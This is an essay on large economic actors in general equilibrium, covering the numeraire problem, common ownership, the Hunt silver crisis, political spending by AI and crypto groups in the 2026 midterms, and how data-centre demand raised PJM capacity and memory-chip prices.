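Owners who spend 1 percent of their income on fish can safely measure profit in grain. Measuring profit in a single good becomes a serious problem only when the company's decisions affect a large part of what its owners buy, as an economy-sized company's decisions probably would.

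Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2023), in *Cournotian duopolistic firms may be Walrasian*, rework Gabszewicz and Vial's example, which has two goods and two firms, each with a single owner. If the firms measure profit in prices scaled to add up to one, the first firm produces 1.76 units of good 1 and 6.47 of good 2. Under Gabszewicz and Vial's measure, it produces 2 and 6.

In the first of these equilibria, the first firm's owner would be better off if the firm stopped maximising profit. She spends three quarters of her income on good 2. If the firm switched to making 1 unit of good 1 and 8 of good 2, its profit would fall by 5 percent, but good 2 would become so much cheaper that she would gain as much as if she had 5 percent more of everything. When both firms maximise their owners' satisfaction instead of profit, the result in this example is the same as under perfect competition.

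Companies with many owners are harder to analyse because their owners can want different prices. Owners of the fish company who eat only grain want a price of 6, and those who eat only fish want 4.47. The economist Oliver Hart, whom Bonanno quotes, points out that a firm would somehow have to combine such preferences into one objective. Neary is right that the choice of unit isn't the underlying problem, but his reply doesn't settle whose tastes should count.

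The numeraire problem is separate from the existence problem, though both can arise in the same economy. *The Foundation of the Theory of Monopolistic Competition Revisited* (1994) shows that the choice of unit also affects the outcome in Roberts and Sonnenschein's two-firm economy.

Gabszewicz and Vial warned that anyone who rejected their theory because of the numeraire would also have to reject the one-market theory of imperfect competition, which has the same difficulty. Judging by the table, however, a one-market analysis can ignore the difficulty when the owners spend very little on the firm's product and the firm barely affects other prices.

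### Large in a sector, small in the economy

Neary's own solution is to let firms be large in their sector but negligible in the economy. He assumes a continuum of sectors, like the continuum of commodities that Hayashi used, with a few firms in each. The firms in a sector compete with each other and know that their output affects the price there. None of them can affect wages, national income or prices elsewhere, so they rationally take these as given.

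This removes all four difficulties. A firm has no influence on wages or its customers' incomes, and its owners spend a negligible share of their income on its product, so the numeraire doesn't matter. Finding an equilibrium is also no harder than when studying a single market.

In the simplest version of Neary's model, the demand for each good is

p = (a − b·x)/λ.

The constants a and b describe consumers' tastes, and λ is the marginal utility of income, or how much an extra dollar is worth to consumers. The rest of the economy affects demand in this sector only through λ. A firm treats λ as fixed, so its perceived demand curve is a straight line. The actual demand curve allows λ to change as incomes and prices change.

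Suppose a = 10, b = 1 and every good costs $6. With an income of $24 per good, consumers buy 4 units of each, and λ is 1. If one sector cuts its price to $5, the perceived demand curve predicts sales of 5 units. This is exact with a continuum of sectors, and even with only ten, actual sales would be 4.99. But if every sector cuts its price to $5 and incomes don't change, consumers can afford only 4.8 units of each good. An extra dollar now buys more, so λ rises to 1.04.

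The perceived curve therefore holds for a firm or sector acting alone but not for all of them acting together. Neary notes that any reasonably large number of sectors would work and that the continuum mainly simplifies the mathematics.

The perceived demand curve comes from Takashi Negishi's 1961 model, the first to put imperfect competition into general equilibrium. Negishi required each firm's curve to pass through the current price and quantity, but its slope could be whatever the firm believed. According to Bonanno, this makes the theory almost empty, because any feasible outcome in which every firm produces something and none makes a loss is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Neary's firms have much less freedom in what they can believe, because the slope of their perceived curves comes from consumers' tastes and λ really is beyond their control.

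The difference between one sector and all sectors also matters for competition policy. With the same demand curve, one worker needed per unit, a wage of $2 and one firm in each sector, each firm sells 4 units at $6. If a second firm enters one sector, output there rises to 5.33 units and the price falls to $4.67.

Now suppose that a second firm enters every sector. All the workers already have jobs, so total output can't rise. Firms compete for workers until the wage reaches $4, and each sector still sells 4 units at $6. Wages go from a third of national income to two thirds, but consumers as a whole have no more goods than before. (These prices use units in which λ stays at 1.)

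This result depends on all sectors having the same costs and on a fixed supply of labour. If costs differ, more competition moves workers to more efficient sectors and raises total welfare. Neary says explicitly that the result is not an argument against competition policy. The result shows that a correct study of one sector can give the wrong answer for a policy that applies to every sector, as with the tax that spread from one town to the whole country.

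Neary's model works well for an economy with many sectors and no dominant company, but by design it can't describe a company that affects national wages.

### Firms that maximise what their owners can buy

Azar and Vives model firms that are large relative to the whole economy. Each firm maximises an average of its shareholders' utilities, weighted in proportion to the shares they hold. Shareholders' utility depends on what their income can buy, so the choice of numeraire no longer affects the results.

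In the basic version, J identical firms produce a single consumer good using only labour. Workers and owners are separate groups. Each owner holds shares in one firm directly and puts a fraction φ of their holdings into an index fund that owns part of every firm. Each firm then maximises its own profit plus κ times the profits of all the others, measured in the consumer good, where

κ = φ(2 − φ) / [(1 − φ)²·J + φ(2 − φ)].

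If owners hold no index funds, κ is 0 and each firm maximises only its own profit. If they hold only index funds, κ is 1 and all the firms act as a single firm. Economists call this overlap in shareholders common ownership.

A firm that hires more people raises wages for every other firm, and the more its owners have invested in those firms, the more this counts against hiring. In equilibrium, the last worker hired produces more than the wage by a percentage called the markdown:

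markdown = H/η, where H = [1 + κ(J − 1)]/J.

Here η is the elasticity of labour supply, and H measures how concentrated the employers are once we allow for common ownership. With four firms and an elasticity of 0.59, the formula gives:

| Share of holdings in the index fund | κ | H | Markdown | Wage as a share of what the last worker produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 42% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 97% | 51% |
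| 100% | 1 | 1 | 169% | 37% |

The number of firms is the same in every row. Unless production has increasing returns to scale, employment, real wages and labour's share of income all fall when there are fewer firms or when common ownership increases.

The firms' power over the price of their product has no effect here, because the owners spend all their profits on that product. They gain nothing from making it expensive for themselves, but they gain from a low real wage.

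In an economy with several sectors, common ownership can help workers. When one firm expands, its product becomes cheaper and the products of other sectors become relatively more expensive. An owner with shares in every sector gains from the higher relative prices in the other sectors, and so has less reason to restrict output in any one of them.

Suppose there are very many sectors with one firm each, and the elasticity of substitution between their products is 3, the value Azar and Vives use. If each owner holds only one firm, the markdown is 50 percent, all of it due to the firms' power over their product prices. If all owners hold only the economy-wide index fund, the effect of that power disappears and the markdown becomes 1/η, where η is the elasticity of labour supply. The markdown then falls to 10 percent if η is 10, which is very high, but rises to 169 percent if η is 0.59. At realistic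 values of η, therefore, economy-wide common ownership is harmful in this model, while extra common ownership within a single industry is harmful at any value.

Neary's approach also depends on who owns the firms. If each owner holds shares in only one firm, Azar and Vives's model becomes Neary's as the number of sectors grows. But if owners diversify quickly enough as that number grows, the firms continue to act partly as one, however small each becomes. With 10,000 sectors and one firm in each, every firm gives each other firm's profit a weight of about 0.01 if owners keep 90 percent of their holdings in the index fund, and a weight of 0.5 if they keep 99 percent there.

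Azar and Vives point out that in Neary's model and others like it, a single representative household owns all the firms, yet each firm maximises its own profit, which no shareholder would want.

Common ownership is widespread. Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold the largest block of shares in almost 90 percent of S&P 500 companies. Azar and Vives use shareholding data on the 1,500 largest American firms to calculate that the average weight firms give to the profits of rivals in the same industry rose from 0.41 in 1985 to 0.72 in 2017. Adjusting for privately held companies lowers these figures to 0.07 and 0.124. Their model then implies that the ratio of price to marginal cost rose from 1.49 to 1.61.

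These weights describe what managers would do if they served shareholders in proportion to their shares. Whether managers do this is disputed. Index fund managers may have little reason to supervise companies closely, and one study that Azar and Vives cited found no actual effect from common ownership among cereal makers, although the potential effects were large. Azar and Vives claim only that common ownership could explain the rise in markups, not that it caused it.

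Busetto and colleagues object on theoretical grounds that if a firm's goal depends on who its shareholders are, people have a reason to trade shares to change that goal. The model leaves this out because it takes ownership as given. Azar and Vives have solved the numeraire problem, but only by adding an assumption about who controls a company.

### Maximising profit as an instruction

The goal of maximising profit is fully defined for a firm that takes prices as given. A baker who can't affect any price needs to know only what bread, flour and labour cost, and how much bread she can make. She can measure her profit in any unit. Any shareholders she has will agree on the goal even if their tastes differ, because a larger profit lets each of them buy more of what they like. Azar and Vives (2018), in *Oligopoly, Macroeconomic Performance, and Competition Policy*, an earlier version of their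 paper, explain that this agreement depends on firms being price takers.

The baker can also follow the instruction without knowing how her hiring affects wages in other trades, or how those wages affect the demand for bread, since she has no noticeable effect on either.

A firm that is large relative to the whole economy can't find its best choice by looking at its own market alone, because its profit depends on how wages, incomes and other prices respond to its decisions.

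The firm could try to learn these responses by experiment. Bonanno describes a proposal by Joaquim Silvestre in which firms make small price changes and estimate their demand curves from the results. This could work reasonably well near the current price if the firm waits long enough for other markets to respond. But the firm would learn little about the effects of a large price change, just as Hulten's theorem is less reliable for large changes in productivity.

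Experiments also can't make the instruction complete. The fish company could know its demand curve perfectly and still not know whether to sell 4 crates or 5.53. A manager, human or AI, could choose either quantity and truthfully tell the owners that profit was as high as possible.

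## How large actors change the rules

A study of one market also takes the law, trade regulations and central bank policy as given. A large actor can change these rules in two ways. The people who make the rules may respond to it, as Denmark's central bank apparently did when Novo Nordisk's dollar earnings pushed up the krone. The actor may also try to shape the rules, for example by lobbying officials or helping friendly candidates win elections.

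### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a statistical relationship may stop holding when policy changes. The relationship reflects people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

The classic example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is

u = 5 − 0.5·(π − πᵉ),

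where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages, all in percent. If prices rise faster than expected, labour is cheap for employers and they hire more. While the central bank keeps inflation around 2 percent, people expect 2 percent, so the data follow the line u = 6 − 0.5·π. A government that relied on this line would expect 6 percent inflation to bring unemployment down to 3 percent. But once people expect 6 percent, unemployment returns to 5 percent and the country still has the inflation.

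Lucas showed that a relationship can break down when policy changes, but not that it always will. Keynesian economists questioned how much his argument explained about the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together, and mostly looked for other causes.

Lucas wrote about how households and firms respond to governments, but similar reasoning applies when regulators respond to a firm. Suppose a fund has never held more than 1 percent of a market and has ten years of data on how its trades move the price. During those years, the exchange had no reason to respond to the fund. If the fund builds a position of 15 percent, the exchange may change its rules, and the old data contain no information about that.

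### The Hunt brothers' silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, sons of a Texas oilman, began buying silver in the early 1970s at about $2 an ounce because they thought it was underpriced. According to *The Silver Crisis of 1980*, a 1982 report by US Securities and Exchange Commission staff, they and a related company held about 195 million ounces by the end of 1979. That was about 15 percent of estimated world stocks and more than American industry used in a year.

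About half of this was in futures contracts, which are agreements to buy silver at a later date for a price set now. The buyer puts down only a deposit, called margin. In December 1979, a $30,000 deposit controlled 5,000 ounces worth more than $170,000. Each day, the losing side of each contract pays the winning side the change in price. The Hunts had futures on about 96.8 million ounces, so they received about $96.8 million each time silver rose by a dollar an ounce. If it fell, they would have to pay at the same rate.

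The sellers had to find this money. The metals dealer Philipp Brothers had sold about 12,000 contracts to protect itself against a fall in the value of its own silver. For every dollar the price rose, it had to pay out $60 million, even though its silver was now worth more. It feared it might need up to $3 billion more.

| Date | Silver price per ounce | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 1979 | about $9 | The Hunts hold about 123 million ounces |
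| 31 December 1979 | $34.45 | They hold about 195 million ounces |
| 17 January 1980 | just over $50 | The price reaches its peak |
| 21 January | about $44 | The New York exchange, Comex, stops new speculative purchases |
| 22 January | about $34 | The Chicago exchange adopts a similar rule for some contracts |
| To 7 March | $31 to $38.50 | The Hunts borrow heavily to meet their payments |
| 10 March | $29.75 | The price starts to fall again |
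| 27 March | $10.80 | The Hunts have stopped paying their brokers |

The authorities were slow to act. ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Crisis* (2009) describes an October 1979 report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, who worried that the Hunts owned perhaps half of the silver being traded on the main exchanges. The commissioners were divided and did nothing. The exchanges began to demand larger deposits, but this had little effect while the price was rising.

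The exchanges tightened their rules further in January. On the 7th, Comex limited the number of contracts a trader could hold for delivery in any one month. According to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, Comex meant this rule to affect the Hunts and spare commercial firms. After the 21st, speculators could trade only to close positions they already had. Two days later, Comex told brokers to count the accounts of several Hunts and their company as one. On 4 February, it doubled the deposit to $60,000 per contract for positions as large as those the Hunts had with some of their brokers. A trader with 10,000 contracts would have had to deposit another $300 million.

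In The New American's *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, Herbert Hunt blames the exchanges for the collapse, arguing that the larger deposits kept small buyers out while the position limits forced large holders to sell. The 23 percent fall on 22 January supports his argument. But silver then stayed above $31 for more than six weeks under the new rules, and the 64 percent fall came in March. According to the SEC report, industrial buyers had also cut back, and high prices had tempted many owners of silver to sell. By March several banks were refusing to lend the Hunts more. Barclays had noticed, among other things, that the Hunts were offering so much silver as security that selling it would lower the price.

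The Hunts and others also alleged that exchange governors had acted out of self-interest, because some of them or their employers had sold silver futures and were losing money as the price rose. A CFTC review found no evidence to prove this. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* reports that in 1985 the CFTC charged the brothers with manipulating the market.

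When the Hunts stopped paying in late March, they owed about $1.75 billion on their silver, not counting the daily payments on their futures, which their brokers had guaranteed. They had about 4,500 contracts of 5,000 ounces each with one broker, Bache. The exchange let most futures prices fall by only $1 a day, so Bache had to pay out 4,500 × 5,000 × $1 = $22.5 million a day. At the end of February, its capital had exceeded the legal minimum by about $38 million.

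Bache asked Comex for relief, and on 26 March Comex cut the required deposits by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache. A group of banks later lent $1.1 billion through a Hunt family oil company so the brothers could refinance their debts. According to the SEC staff, it had seemed for six days that a default by the Hunts might seriously disrupt the American financial system.

The size of the Hunts' holdings helped cause these rule changes, since some of the rules applied only to very large positions. Comex first tightened its rules against the Hunts, then loosened them when one of their brokers was in trouble. But the danger to the lenders came from debt as well as size. A family that had bought the same silver with its own money would have lost a fortune in March but could still have paid everyone it owed.

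### Market power and political power

The Hunts could not stop Comex from changing its rules, but some companies can influence the rules they work under. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that market power and political power can reinforce each other. A company with high profits can afford to spend more on politics. It can then use its influence to keep competitors out, which raises its profits again. Zingales called this a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family of Renaissance Florence.

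Market power and political power feed back on each other, as the prices of fish and beef do. The strength of this feedback depends on how much market power adds to political power, multiplied by how much political power adds to market power. If either effect is weak, later rounds of feedback hardly matter.

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, studied the first link by looking at what companies do after a merger. In their model, firms lobby for a regulation that increases demand for their product, such as a tax on foreign substitutes. Suppose that each unit costs $1 to make and that customers will buy Q units at a price of 11 − Q dollars. Two competing firms would earn $11.11 each, and a monopoly would earn $25. If a regulation raises what customers will pay by $1 a unit, each competitor gains $2.33. A monopoly gains $5.25, which is more than the two competitors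 gain together, because competition between them reduces their gain. Merging therefore gives the firms more reason to lobby for the regulation.

The data cover federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017 by companies registered with the SEC. Cowgill and colleagues treated merging companies as a single unit before and after the merger, so that combining two existing lobbying budgets wouldn't count as an increase. They first compared each unit's spending before and after its merger, allowing for other trends. But a company might merge and lobby more for the same reason, such as a new product. They therefore also used the fact that mergers tend to come in economy-wide waves, which affect some kinds of company more than others for reasons that probably have little to do with any one company's lobbying plans.

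With both methods, the average merger was followed by an extra $70,000 to $180,000 of lobbying per half year, an increase of roughly 15 to 35 percent. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and this result is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Companies were also 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their own lobbying team for the first time. Only 8 percent of them had lobbied at the start of the period.

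The increases were larger when the merging companies were large and when they were in the same industry. Any merger creates a bigger company, so the industry result suggests that reduced competition matters as well as size. But companies in the same industry also want more of the same things from government, which could make it easier for them to lobby together.

Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper by Cowgill and colleagues, called the evidence preliminary and not yet robust enough for antitrust enforcers. Cowgill and colleagues also cite a descriptive study by McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) that found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. Small firms can also lobby through a trade association, so an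 industry can be politically strong without any large companies.

None of this measures the second link, what companies get for their money. The sums are small compared with what is at stake. Even an extra $180,000 per half year is 0.07 percent of profits for a company that earns $500 million a year. In 2003 the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and two co-authors asked why there was so little money in American politics when government decisions are worth so much to companies. If money reliably bought favourable rules, companies should spend far more.

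Political money may buy little, or a threat to spend may work without much actual spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, writes that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency lobby, got much of its influence from lawmakers' fear of it. In Ohio, crypto groups then spent more than $64 million against the Senate candidate Sherrod Brown, who won anyway. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid.

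### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors spent money on opposing sides of the November 2026 US congressional elections. Most of it went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First favours stricter safeguards, and Anthropic is an important backer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend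 the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of this went on one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, although his side had spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation either.

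In the general election, the AI groups mostly kept to safe seats. The competitive race they spent the most on was in South Carolina, where, by Stan's count, groups linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White counted twelve competitive races as decided by the morning after the election, and the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of them. Public First had spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, but a candidate it had supported in the Alabama primary lost the general election.

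The results don't prove that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was right when he said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Groups may spend most where their candidate is in trouble, so comparing spending with results can mislead, just as comparing the price of whiting with sales can. Graddy could use storms to separate supply from demand, but there is nothing similar for these races. Victories in safe seats don't show that the money worked either, because those candidates would have won anyway.

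*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. The Democrats then won control of Congress, helped by anger about data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The industry's growth was therefore provoking new rules while its donors were spending money to influence them.

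Losing elections doesn't end a company's influence either. Lobbying is mostly aimed at particular officials and committees, and companies can lobby whoever wins.

It is hard to tell how much of this political spending is due to the size of AI companies. Some of the largest donations came from rich individuals, and people from two leading AI companies supported opposing sides. White puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million, which suggests crypto groups spent about $170 million, more than twice as much as AI groups. Crypto is the smaller industry by most measures, but its companies also had a lot to gain or lose from the next Congress's laws.

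## Electricity and memory chips: the AI build-out as a test

Companies that train and run AI systems need electricity and memory chips, and so do households and other industries. If AI companies were price takers in these markets even collectively, their growth would barely affect what others pay. In the largest American electricity market, AI companies as a group are no longer price takers.

### What a capacity auction buys

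PJM Interconnection coordinates the flow of power to 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia (Behr 2026, *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025*). It runs one market for electricity and another for capacity, which is a promise to be available. A power station that sells capacity earns money for being ready to run during a "delivery year", from June to May, even if no one needs its power. The payments help keep open stations that couldn't cover their costs from electricity sales alone.

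PJM forecasts peak demand up to three years ahead and adds a reserve, which should limit forced blackouts to about one every ten years. Owners of power stations then offer capacity at auction, and all the successful bidders in an area get the same price. PJM draws the demand curve itself, because most households pay a tariff that gives them no reason to use less when power is scarce. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, says the price is at its maximum if the auction buys 99 percent of the requirement, half of that at 101.5 percent, and zero at 106 percent. Near the top of the curve, a 2.5 percent change in quantity can therefore halve or double the price.

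| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Share of charges due to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 38% |

At these prices, a station with 500 megawatts of capacity earns $5.3 million for 2024/25 and $59 million for 2028/29, without doing anything differently.

The last column is based on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. The company recalculated each auction without the data centres and compared the totals. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion to data centres over the four auctions, or 46.2 percent of all capacity charges.

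A price cap held down prices in the last three auctions, which limited how much data centres could add to the bill, so the falling percentages don't mean that data centres matter less. Without the cap, their share would have been about 74 percent in both 2026/27 and 2027/28, according to the figures in Lahvis and colleagues.

Data centres accounted for 7,927 megawatts, or about 5 percent, of forecast peak demand for 2025/26. Including the large new loads, mostly data centres, raised total charges by 174 percent but the capacity bought by only 1.7 percent. This implies a supply elasticity of about 0.02, so even a buyer with a small market share can change the price substantially.

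### Why 46 percent and 9 percent are both right

Data centres also accounted for 9 percent of PJM's wholesale power price from January to July 2026, or $10.48 of the $116.53 per megawatt-hour, according to the same monitor (Utility Dive, 2026). This share is much lower than 46 percent because capacity made up only 17 percent of the wholesale price in the first half of 2026, while electricity itself made up 64 percent.

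The full effect is probably larger than 9 percent. That figure includes what data centres add through the capacity market, but not any effect on the price of electricity or transmission. It also covers only part of the $29.4 billion, because customers will pay the charges from these auctions until May 2029.

However, data centres do not explain the whole increase in wholesale costs, from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026. Capacity accounted for about a third of the increase and electricity for most of the rest. Electricity was unusually expensive in January, at $155 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 to $48 from March to June. Behr attributes the entire 56 percent rise in wholesale costs in 2025 to current and planned data centres, which looks too simple given this breakdown. Monitoring Analytics points out that data centres did not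 cause all of the increase even in capacity costs.

The monitor's estimates also cover every kind of data centre, including those that store photographs or run company payrolls. AI is the main reason to expect so many new ones, but it must account for less than the full $29.4 billion.

### Slow supply and changed rules

The estimates for 2025/26 imply that the price without data centres would have been very roughly $100 per megawatt-day. That is still more than three times the previous year's price, so something else must have changed too.

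One such change was to how PJM counts capacity. A power station can sell only as much capacity as PJM expects it to contribute when the grid is under stress. PJM adopted a new method of calculating this for the 2025/26 auction, and as a result the same stations could sell less capacity.

Supply is also slow to respond. A data centre can open in two or three years, but in PJM a new gas-fired station has taken an average of 7.4 years just to get from application to a grid connection agreement. By the end of 2025, customers around the world had ordered 110 gigawatts of gas turbines, but manufacturers could make only 60 to 70. Some estimates of the cost of a new gas-fired station doubled, from under $1,500 per kilowatt for stations due in 2026 and 2027 to about $3,000 by early 2026.

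Data centres raise the demand for generating capacity. They also raise the cost of supplying it, because they are partly responsible for the turbine shortage, along with coal plant closures and the Middle East's move from oil to gas. Sraffa argued that Marshall's method needs demand and the cost of supply to be independent, and here they clearly are not.

There is no single correct way to divide the price rise between data centres and slow supply. The monitor estimates prices without the data centres but with supply as slow as it was. If the data centres stayed but new power stations could open within a year, most of the price rise would probably disappear too, so the shares attributed to the two causes would add up to more than 100 percent. The monitor is right that capacity would be far cheaper without data centres, but this doesn't make slow supply a minor cause.

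PJM buys capacity to meet the demand that utilities expect from data centres, some of which may never arrive. In summer 2025, demand from large new users was 12 to 14 percent higher than forecast in two zones, while in three others none of the expected new demand appeared. An announced data centre can therefore raise everyone's electricity bills years before anyone knows whether it will be built.

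### Who pays for new power stations

Pennsylvania's governor complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that the capacity price was unjust. FERC then accepted a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, which now apply through 2029/30. Pennsylvania puts the savings for customers at $45 billion over four years.

The cap may also discourage new power stations. A new gas-fired station needs from nearly $400 to more than $500 per megawatt-day from the capacity market, according to the consultancy Brattle's higher estimates. PJM calls the problem a "credibility trap". High prices are supposed to attract investors, but they also lead politicians to intervene, and investors who expect this don't build. This is an example of the Lucas critique. But even at $500, manufacturers would not have time to make more turbines, so in the short run the cap probably saves customers a lot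 of money and prevents little new capacity.

PJM's last two auctions fell short of its target. It wanted a reserve of 20 percent and got 14.4 percent, and the latest shortfall was about 6,800 megawatts. PJM proposed to buy the missing capacity in a "backstop" auction, at a price fixed for 15 years. If data centres then failed to open, or closed after five years, other customers might have to keep paying for that capacity. Maryland's ratepayer advocate warned of up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

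FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. The Department of Energy agrees that data centres should bear the cost. In *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), it urges PJM to let large users "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need and to stop households from subsidising them.

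By early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users, and the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) gives the original target as 6,800 megawatts. If the September auction had gone ahead, it could have committed customers for 15 years to capacity that, about six weeks later, the utilities no longer expected to need.

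PJM also wanted the right to cut off new large users first in a shortage unless they had brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). PJM then proposed studying requests from large users and new power stations together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

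Monitoring Analytics would go further and give data centres a separate auction, in which only new power stations could sell (Utility Dive). Other customers would then pay a capacity price that didn't depend on data centres. The separation would be incomplete, because anyone building power stations for data centres would still compete with other buyers for turbines.

### From AI servers to phones and cars

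The effect works similarly in the market for memory chips, although that market has no central auction. Phones, computers and cars use a type of memory called DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on. AI processors need much faster access to their data, so they use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of each other and mounted right beside the processor.

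High-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM are made from the same silicon wafers, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's supply of both. In 2024 Micron said that high-bandwidth memory took about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of storage. AI servers also use a good deal of ordinary DRAM.

Suppose manufacturers have 100 wafers for ordinary memory and move 20 of them to high-bandwidth memory. The supply of ordinary memory falls by 20 percent, but AI companies gain only as much storage as 7 of those wafers would have provided as ordinary memory. If the elasticity of demand is −0.5, the price of ordinary memory has to rise by 56 percent for demand to match the reduced supply. New factories could reverse this, but they take years to build.

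The effect of higher memory prices on a product depends on how much of its cost is memory. If memory makes up 15 percent of the cost of a phone, the phone becomes about 8 percent more expensive to make. A $30,000 car with $50 worth of memory costs only $28 more. The higher price therefore matters little to carmakers, but they can't finish a car without the memory, so they have a lot to lose if a supplier gives priority to larger customers. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to serve larger customers in faster-growing markets.

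AI's effect on phone prices is harder to estimate than data centres' effect on the price of electricity capacity. The monitor can recalculate a capacity auction without the data centres because it has a record of every offer, but nobody has a comparable record of offers to buy or sell memory. Memory prices also move in cycles for other reasons. Manufacturers cut production in 2023 after a glut, so some recovery in prices was likely even without AI.

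### Many companies, one price

The large actor in both markets is an industry whose members compete with each other, so their combined effect on prices is bigger than if one company owned all of it.

Suppose data centres buy 5 percent of PJM's capacity, supply is as inflexible as it was in 2025/26, and demand is as steep as the top of PJM's curve. If a single company owned all the data centres, each extra megawatt would cost it almost twice the market price, so it would have a strong reason to expand slowly, like the hotel chain buying whiting. If ten equal companies owned them instead, an extra megawatt would cost the company buying it only about 10 percent more than the market price, because the other nine and every household would pay the rest of the extra cost.

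People at these companies decided to build the data centres, and no AI system chose to raise the price of electricity or memory. Prices would have risen just as much if the machines had been doing something useless. What happened in PJM is therefore evidence about what happens when AI systems need a lot of an input, whatever their aims.

Higher capacity prices have little effect on AI companies. A 100-megawatt data centre would pay about $12 million a year for capacity at $325 per megawatt-day, while the chips inside it can cost billions. Someone forecasting the growth of AI could ignore the capacity price with little error, but would miss its large effect on everyone else in the region. That effect is more likely to feed back to AI companies through the rules, if regulators or voters stop data centres from connecting.

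These effects are also small relative to the national economy. The $29.4 billion is about $7 billion a year, or roughly 0.02 percent of American GDP. Spread evenly over 67 million people, that is about $110 each per year, although businesses and the data centres themselves pay part of it.

### When a higher price is a problem

The standard economic defence of such price increases is that they are pecuniary externalities, which transfer money without making society as a whole poorer. When a household pays $10 more for capacity, the owner of a power station receives $10 more. The higher price also directs capacity to the buyers willing to pay most for it and rewards anyone who builds more. This argument is correct if competition is perfect and there is a market for everything that matters to people. Nobody could then be made better off without making someone else worse off.

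Even so, the household is $10 poorer, and it may not own shares in power stations. In theory, the winners could compensate the losers, but usually they don't.

In PJM, the price also has little of the effect that the defence assumes. The cap stops it from rising to the level that might attract investors, most households never see it, and new power stations take years to connect. Lahvis and colleagues cite the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which expects customers to pay $163 billion for capacity up to 2033. By its estimate, only 7 percent of this would pay for new supply, and existing stations would get the other 93 percent. Some of that money keeps open stations that would otherwise close, but much of it probably pays owners for what they would have done anyway.

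Some of the harm is direct rather than through prices. When PJM runs short of power in an emergency, it cuts off particular areas according to the engineering of the grid, regardless of who has paid for capacity. If data centres connect before there is enough generation to supply them, a household that has paid all its bills may lose power. This is a direct externality, like smoke from a smokehouse, so the usual defence of price changes does not cover it.

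Debt creates another exception. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986) that pecuniary externalities can make an economy less efficient when people lack information or can't insure against some risks. Suppose a company owns a data centre worth $100 million and has borrowed 80 percent of its value, the most its lender allows. If similar data centres fall in price by 10 percent, the limit drops from $80 million to $72 million and the company has to repay $8 million at once. It may have to sell the data centre, which lowers prices again and puts the next borrower in the same position. Sellers don't take account of this effect on other borrowers. Barclays was worried about a fall of this kind when the Hunts offered it their silver as security.

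## Many copies of one AI system acting in a market

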